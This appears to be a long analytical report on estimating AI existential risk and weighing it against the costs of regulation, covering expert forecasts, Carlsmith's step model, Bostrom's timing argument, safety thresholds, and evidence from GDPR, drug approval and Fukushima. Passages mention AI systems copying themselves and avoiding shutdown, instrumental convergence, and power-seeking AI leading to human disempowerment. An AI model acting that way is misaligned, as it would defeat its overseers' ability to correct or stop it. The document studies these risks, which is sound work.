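The two sides understood each other well enough to summarize each other's arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. They also agreed that AI would become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried expert an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

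The skeptics and the worried experts disagreed about what would happen next. The skeptics expected AI to take much longer to become vastly more capable than people, and they expected fewer systems to develop goals that could lead to extinction. They thought killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and they had more confidence in society's response. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried expert said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

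Over a longer period, the gap was much smaller. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The median worried expert gave a 40% chance. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about timing. This matters for regulation because a government that expects the danger in 400 years has time to wait for evidence.

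The participants found few questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

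Better questions are hard to find, because people's estimates already allow for what they expect to learn. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal 25%. This small rise is more likely than the large drop.

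Deeper differences remained. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted demonstrations of danger. The worried experts were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and they pointed out that many large mammals went extinct because humans arrived. Members of both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That may be sensible, but it suggests that people's estimates depend partly on what their peers believe.

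The skeptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25% chance. This is right for any rule light enough to be worthwhile at 1%, such as incident reporting, but a more burdensome rule could be worthwhile at 25% but not at 1%.

The project had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts would react to a long debate. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests a different explanation for the disagreement, which is that many experts don't know the arguments. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with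 very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Field's result might mean that people become more worried when they learn the arguments, but it could also mean that people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. The debate gives the second explanation some support, since the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and their median estimate hardly changed.

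### Estimates built from steps

Another way to estimate the risk is to divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the estimate covers only catastrophes that occur by 2070.

| Step | Probability |
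|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% |
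| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, since a critic can accept most of the steps and reject one. But small changes compound. If each of the first five probabilities were a tenth higher, the result would be 8.3%, and if each were a tenth lower, it would be 3.0%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figure also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

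In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates argued that single figures don't show how uncertain each step is. He collected other people's probabilities for Carlsmith's steps and combined them at random in simulations. His central estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, because most combinations included at least one probability low enough to make the product small.

As a simpler example, suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives an average risk of 6.25%. But in the middle case, two steps are at 10% and two are at 90%, so the risk is only 0.81%. The average is much higher because in one case out of 16 all four steps are at 90%, which makes the risk 66%.

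An estimate of what the risk probably is should therefore be less than 1%, but a calculation of expected loss should use 6.25%, because the one terrible case in 16 counts in proportion to its probability. Being unsure about the steps doesn't reduce that figure if the uncertainties are independent, and the figure could be much higher if they aren't. For example, if the four steps were equally likely to all be at 10% or all be at 90%, the average risk would be 33%.

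### Choosing an average

The same problem arises when an official has to combine many people's answers into a single number. Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that AI will kill every American within ten years as 0.001%, 0.1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The median is the middle answer, the mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. The last column shows the most that a rule removing a tenth of the risk could cost and still be worthwhile.

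| Average | Probability | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.5% | $1.7 trillion |
| Median | 2% | $6.8 trillion |
| Mean | 7.4% | $25 trillion |

The $3 trillion rule fails on the geometric mean but passes on the other two measures. A $10 trillion rule would pass only on the arithmetic mean.

The mean is the right choice for calculating expected loss if the official considers each forecaster equally likely to be right. The risk then has a one-in-five chance of being 30%, a one-in-five chance of being 5%, and so on. Multiplying each possible risk by the loss and by one-fifth, and adding the results, gives the mean times the loss. The median would still be 2% if the two most worried forecasters had said 2.1% instead of 30% and 5%, although the expected loss would be far smaller.

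One person can dominate the mean. The forecaster who said 30% accounts for 6 of its 7.4 percentage points, and an answer of 90% would have raised it to 19.4%. If the official thinks this person is careless or exaggerating, the best solution is to give the answer less weight in the mean. For example, giving it a weight of 5% and dividing the rest equally among the other four would lower the mean to about 3.2%. The median also limits the effect of exaggeration, but it does not reflect how extreme the high answers are, even when there are good reasons for them.

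Medians of the tournament forecasts were considerably more accurate than typical individual forecasts on the questions that have resolved. This is a good reason to use a median to forecast something like a test score, but it doesn't show that a median gives the right expected loss from a disaster.

A geometric mean treats a change from 0.001% to 0.01% the same as one from 1% to 10%, so it gives a lot of influence to people who choose very small numbers. A single answer of zero makes the whole average zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros in the 2022 tournament to avoid this. That excludes the most skeptical participants, and six of the seven people who answered zero on extinction caused by AI were superforecasters.

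The choice of average also makes a large difference in actual surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 results, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%, so an official who used the mean would calculate an expected loss more than three times as large.

### Agreement among language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the estimates from 241 language models varied much less than those from the researchers who had answered AI Impacts' question. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause 88% of the time.

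More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. This might mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, but price is only a rough guide to capability. Newer models didn't give higher estimates, but their estimates were closer together.

Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately would be. The models learned from much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models in similar ways to give acceptable answers. If the shared text exaggerates or understates the risk, all the models could be wrong in the same direction.

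Shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, then by a standard formula, averaging the answers of n models is as informative as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent answers. Nobody has measured c for this question. If it were 0.1, the 241 models would be as informative as about ten independent judgments, and if it were 0.5, as two.

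## How much an existential loss should count

An official who had a reliable probability of catastrophe would still need L, the size of the loss, to use the break-even test. The worked example set L at $3,400 trillion by applying the value of a statistical life to every living American, and it left out everyone who would have lived later. Whether to include those people is an ethical choice, and including them can make L 10,000 times as large.

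Some people count only those who are alive now. On this view, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills everybody, but someone who never comes into existence loses nothing. Others include future generations but discount them, so that a life counts for less the later it comes. Still others give every life the same weight, no matter when it is lived.

Suppose that the United States would have 3.4 million births a year, slightly fewer than now, and that each of those lives is also worth $10 million. The last column shows the break-even probability for the $3 trillion rule if it removes a tenth of the risk.

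| Who counts | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Americans now alive | $3,400 trillion | 0.9% |
| Future Americans too, discounted at 3% a year | $4,500 trillion | 0.7% |
| Future Americans too, discounted at 1% a year | $6,800 trillion | 0.4% |
| Future Americans for a million years, in full | $34 million trillion | 1 in 1.1 million |

Discounting future lives at 3% a year gives nearly the same answer as ignoring future generations, so most of the disagreement is about whether to discount at all. At that rate, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, commonly consider such discounting inappropriate. A better reason to give distant generations less weight is that something else might wipe out humanity before they exist. But that would justify only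 a discount rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction, and hardly anyone thinks that risk is as high as 3%.

The person-affecting view also has a difficulty, because if only living people count, a war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose example Thorstad (2023) retells in *High risk, low reward*, thought it would be many times worse, because no later generations would ever live.

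### Ten million years of delay

Someone who counts future lives in full might expect to favor speed. Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity could lose by settling other star systems later than it could have. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support 10^10 people. That makes 10^23 people per century, so every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

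But extinction would lose all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves an expected 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that such a cut would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed.

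By the same arithmetic, a rule that delayed AI by ten years would use up one hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by more than one in 100 million. Even a long ban would easily meet that threshold if it made humanity safer overall.

The threat of extinction might not justify delaying AI indefinitely, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and safe AI would end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from pandemics and war. Waiting for the first year removes 0.5 percentage points of risk from AI and adds 0.1 from the other dangers, so it's worth it. After about 15 years, the risk from AI is down to 1%, and another year of waiting gains nothing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent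 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

### People who will die anyway

Counting only people now alive makes much greater risks acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

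He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching immediately, instead of never, then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97.1%.

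That figure depends heavily on the extra centuries of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%. If people could live 1,400 years but discounted later years at 3% a year, it would be about 44%, because discounting would make most of the extra centuries count for almost nothing.

A government could also launch later, after more safety research. The table shows how the best waiting time in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends on how much of the remaining risk this research removes each year.

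| Risk if launched today | 10% removed a year, no discounting | 10% removed a year, 3% discounting | 1% removed a year, no discounting | 1% removed a year, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | No wait |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | No wait | 29 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 14.3 years | 76 years |

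In the first column of waiting times, about 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting makes sense only while research reduces the risk fast enough to make up for those deaths. Under these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

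With a starting risk of 5% and the same rate of safety progress, a government should therefore launch immediately if it counts only living people. In the earlier example, which counted future generations in full, it should wait 15 years. Two governments could agree on every forecast and still choose different launch dates because they value future generations differently.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. His more detailed models therefore often favor developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens the best waiting time.

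The case for building superintelligence quickly is weaker if medicine could improve without it. Bostrom imagines a breakthrough that soon cuts age-related decline by 90%. People might then do best to wait 50 years, because their risk of dying in that time would be no higher than it is over about ten years today.

Most people also care about more than their own life expectancy. An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and feared that people would quote it as a vague case for acceleration. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and doesn't claim to show that a particular policy is right. His results are best read as the answer for one ethical view. A voter who cares about both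 her own survival and her grandchildren's world would choose a longer wait than the table gives.

### When high risk continues

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but he doubts that this makes reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century's risk is taken into account is

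v × (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone halves this century's risk. If the risk was 20%, that removes 10 percentage points, and surviving the century is worth five centuries, so the benefit is 0.1 × 5, or half a century. If the risk was 2%, it removes only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again half a century. The benefits are equal because halving a higher risk removes more danger but saves a shorter future.

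In the same model, if the risk continues at 20% a century, Bostrom's one-percentage-point cut is worth five years of human existence instead of more than 10 million.

Even if later centuries are better than ours, reducing existential risk is very valuable only if the risk is low. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of a century grows with the square of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 4.5 centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, and about 5 million if it is 0.02%. If the value of a century does not grow, removing a tenth of the risk in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century like ours at 20% risk.

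In the worked example, four centuries of births would add about 1.4 billion Americans to the 340 million now alive. That would make L five times as large and lower the break-even probability of the $3 trillion rule from 0.9% to about 0.2%, which is still far above one in 1.1 million. Thorstad's argument gives no reason to set L below its original value, which counted only living people.

The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. If humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", surviving this century could lead to a very long and safe future. Thorstad considers this the best defense of Bostrom's conclusion but thinks the evidence for it is weak. The risk would have to become extraordinarily low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that even a 0.001% risk every thousand years would leave only a 0.0045% chance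 of surviving for a billion years.

But a defender of Bostrom's argument doesn't need to be confident that the danger will end. If there is just a 1% chance that humanity becomes permanently safe and lasts a billion years, cutting today's risk by one percentage point is still worth an expected 100,000 years. Superintelligence itself might bring about that safety. Bostrom thinks it could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Someone who believes this has a reason to want superintelligence eventually, and an even stronger reason to make sure it's safe.

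### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

That defense relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous future, which can lead to strange choices. Suppose a project has a one-in-10^15 chance of saving a future with 10^23 people. Its expected benefit is 100 million lives, so someone who simply multiplied would choose it over saving 99 million people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. If governments reasoned this way, the most far-fetched threats could determine every decision, provided enough lives were at stake.

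One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and people can divide a risk into pieces that each fall below it. A hundred measures that each reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10 million would all be ignored, although together they would reduce it by one in 100,000.

Another approach is to put a ceiling on value, so that each additional trillion lives adds less than the one before. A tiny chance of a vast future then can't outweigh everything else. But close to the ceiling, saving a billion people would hardly count, which seems wrong to anyone who thinks those people matter as much as any others.

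It's also reasonable to be more skeptical of a claim when it involves more lives. A stranger who says he can save ten people is easier to believe than one who says he can save 10^23. This lets us dismiss many far-fetched threats, but the probability that a claim is true doesn't necessarily fall as fast as the number of lives rises.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it has awkward results too. Most people would give up a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a thousand times as large. If they keep making such trades, they end up with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid that, they have to refuse a trade at some point, even though it looks just as good as the ones they accepted.

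None of this is a good reason to dismiss a risk of several percent. AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, and people routinely insure against less likely losses. If the risk were 2%, the $3 trillion rule would have a two-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and even that isn't tiny. The worry about fanaticism applies more to someone who puts the whole risk at one in a billion, or to a small project that would barely change it.

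### Limits on acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries often set a maximum probability for a disaster instead of comparing its expected cost with the benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the British limits for nuclear plants, under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that US reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

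The AI researchers' 5% estimate for the risk of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years is about one in 2,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. If all of it were a risk of death, it would be five times the level Britain considers unacceptable for a nuclear plant. Neil Thompson of MIT made a similar comparison after the Delphi study of 272 experts, telling MIT Sloan that people would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

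AI with a one-in-2,000 yearly risk might pass the break-even test if it cured enough diseases, but it would still fail a fixed limit like the British standard. That standard works partly because society has other ways to generate electricity. Nobody knows of another way to get everything that superintelligence might provide, so advocates of a strict limit have to accept that many people could die whom superintelligence might have saved.

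Engineers can also estimate a reactor's risk from tests of its parts and records of past failures, but they can't do this for AI that nobody has built. AI companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds, taking extra precautions when a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon. The safety framework from xAI, Elon Musk's company, mentions a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but doesn't give a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 0% on setting a fully numerical limit.

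*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the board of a joint AGI project set such limits and require developers to show that they meet them. The limit could be stricter for an irreversible loss of control than for other dangers. But the paper acknowledges that developers may be unable to show this conclusively before they train a very advanced system. Enforcing the standard strictly could then amount to a ban.

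### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would in effect operate on about 8 billion people, including those who had refused. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to developers and governance bodies. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* adds that the people most exposed often have the least influence over how companies develop and use AI.

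Developers may also want to take more risk than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors would rationally accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, even if they value their own survival. For example, someone who cared only about living longer could accept the risks in Bostrom's table without considering the loss of future generations.

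Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because a healthy 20-year-old might refuse the risk of an early launch and a dying patient might refuse the delay. A vote is more practical, and it gives the public a say that a decision by a company's board doesn't. But the US Congress represents only about 4% of the people human extinction would kill, so even a democratic decision in one country would impose the risk on everyone else.

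*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much risk US officials might accept. It reports a survey of 111 US national security practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees. The survey included questions about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI, and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050.

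On the first question, 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. On the second, 40% put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

The most widely quoted result is that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. For 45% of the 56, the risk estimate was in a higher range than the limit. For the other 16%, both were in the same range, and the ranges were wide enough that someone could have put the risk at 1% and the limit at 4%. So fewer than half of the 56 clearly put the risk above their own limit.

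The survey also concerns a disaster much smaller than extinction, since ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity. Most respondents put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, which probably attracted those already interested in AI risk. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence. However, Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey closed just before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which might have made respondents more worried.

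When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents preferred a balance, 29% favored speed and 32% favored safety, but only 12% strongly prioritized safety. So at least 20 of the 34 people who put the risk at or above their limit didn't strongly prioritize safety, which means they didn't all treat the limit as a reason to stop.

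## What regulation and delay would cost

The break-even test needs a figure for C, the full cost of a rule. The $3 trillion in the worked example was only an illustration, and real estimates range from about €1 million per AI model to trillions of dollars, largely because people count different things. Compliance costs are what companies and governments spend to follow and enforce a rule. Lost innovation is the value of products that nobody makes because of the rule. Delay costs are the lives, health and income that people lose because a product arrives late.

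### Compliance

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it expected compliance to cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) equates this with up to 4% to 5% of investment in "high-risk" AI, such as systems that assess students, and adds another 2% to 5% for verification. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and developers of the rest would have no compulsory costs.

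The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost more than €30 billion. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study behind the official estimate, calls this a gross exaggeration in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The study found that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the company had none of the required practices in place. CEPS thinks the Center applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone reduces the Center's estimate to about €3 billion, and companies that already met some of the requirements would pay less.

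They also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to check its products. The €30 billion estimate included their cost, according to its author in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI already had such systems. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A large company could easily afford this, but a startup with ten employees might have to hire several fewer engineers.

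An estimate made before a law passes can miss a large part of the law's cost. In 2021, the European Commission accepted that small firms would bear similar costs to large ones. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the law, acknowledges that the burden falls disproportionately on smaller companies and projects savings of €297 million to €433 million. At least half of the savings would come from dropping a duty to train staff about AI, which lawmakers added after the original estimate.

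Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules cost, because they haven't taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

Most of these figures concern particular uses of AI. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of applying the strictest draft then under negotiation to the most capable general-purpose models. The analysis measures a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

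| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Compliance takes up a smaller share of the investment in larger models because paperwork costs the same for every model and testing costs rise much more slowly than the cost of chips. The Future Society assumed that a company would need five extra employees for three to five months, an outside evaluation and new documentation. It wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low figures. But even if the true cost were a hundred times its estimate, it would be about 7% of the investment in the largest model. The estimate also leaves out the cost of releasing a model later, which is a more serious problem.

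US state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones available, exempt nearly every company. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only those that also earn over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but all covered developers must report critical incidents within 15 days. The analysis estimates that the state's Justice Department will spend about $2 million a year on eight staff, but it doesn't estimate developers' costs. Supporters of the bill called its requirements minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily.

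*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the US law firm Wiley, describes a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The law uses the same thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A company doesn't have to write a separate report if it already publishes the required information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* mentions a provision to defray the regulator's costs.

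If such laws made ten developers each hire 50 more people at $500,000 a year, they would cost $2.5 billion over ten years. If they removed a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American, they would be worth their cost if the probability of that catastrophe were above about 1 in 140,000. If they removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,400. Compliance costs alone are therefore a weak argument against reporting duties for the largest developers.

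### Apps and startups after Europe's privacy law

Critics of over-regulation worry more about products that never appear. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. When the law took effect, more than a third of available apps left the store, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

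The loss matters because some of the missing apps would probably have been good ones. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. Suppose 100 developers each have an idea for an app, five of the apps would become very popular, and a new law makes 47 developers give up. If all the developers knew in advance how their apps would do, the law would stop only the worst 47. If they couldn't predict this at all, it would stop two or three of the five successes on average.

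The evidence is closer to the second case. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, would fall by 32% in the long run.

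The law covers any company that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever it is based. The researchers therefore had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison, so something else that happened in 2018 could explain part of the drop. However, in a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The 32% figure leaves out the value of privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, although they had already been moving in that direction.

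Investors also pulled back. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* compares funding for young technology companies in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the data cover more than two years before the EU adopted the law and almost a year after it took effect. European companies made fewer deals and raised less money, and the newest companies and those that relied on data lost most.

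A press release from the research group DCI on an analysis by two of the same economists reports that the number of deals per month fell by 26.1% and the average amount raised by 33.8%, which together would cut total investment roughly in half. A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, looked only at American investors and found a smaller effect. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the number of EU deals these investors led fell by 20.63% compared with deals in US companies, and the amounts by 13.15%.

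These comparisons may exaggerate the loss. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals, and ten moved from Europe to the United States because of the law. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but its 90 would be 18% fewer than the United States' 110, and the world total would be unchanged. Both studies also end soon after the law took effect, so they can't show whether investment recovered.

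Levine thinks Europe's cautious regulation is a main reason its technology industry is so much smaller than America's. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 American startups attracted 165% more venture capital. But Europe differs from the United States in many other ways, including its languages and capital markets, and most of the seven American companies were far ahead before 2018. The studies of apps and startups are better evidence because they at least compare the periods before and after a particular law.

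Rules for a few frontier developers would cause much less of this if they had thresholds like California's. GDPR affected hundreds of thousands of small developers, for whom a lawyer's bill could decide whether a product was worth making. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and compliance would add little to what they spend. But thousands of other companies build products on those models, and nobody can predict which products will succeed. A rule that kept a frontier model off the market could prevent many of these products from appearing, even if the rule applied to just one company.

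### Drugs and electricity

Drug approval is closer to what a licensing system for AI would involve. In 1962, the United States began to require proof that a new drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the law. They introduced about 16. He found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and he estimated that it cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs would have.

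Peltzman blamed the whole decline on the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which had no such requirement in the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law may therefore have doubled the cost of developing a drug, while something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, tripled it.

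Later research looked at drugs that arrived late. In 1992, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs approved during this period and later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, so the estimated benefit of faster reviews was at least two and a half times the harm.

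The drug studies are good evidence that an approval requirement can lead to many deaths, and that hiring enough reviewers can prevent some of them. A government that licensed AI models without paying for expert staff would probably cause avoidable harm in the same way. But a bad drug harms only the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model that caused human extinction would kill people who had never used it, and no one could withdraw it afterward.

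*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, examines what happened when Japan withdrew a technology that people already depended on. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists compared price changes, electricity use and deaths in 21 large cities. When prices rose, people used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

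The study concluded that the nuclear shutdown killed more people than the accident that prompted it. But closing other reactors couldn't undo that accident, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the expected deaths from future accidents that it made less likely. If the reactors would otherwise have had a 1% chance of an accident that killed 100,000 people, closing them would have saved 1,000 lives on average, which is still fewer than the number of people killed by higher electricity prices.

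A rule that delays the next AI model wouldn't have the same effect, because people would keep the AI they already use. An emergency shutdown of existing systems might have that effect, especially once hospitals and power companies depend on them.

### Driverless cars

A smaller case is in progress in California, which barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that no collisions or injuries resulted. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

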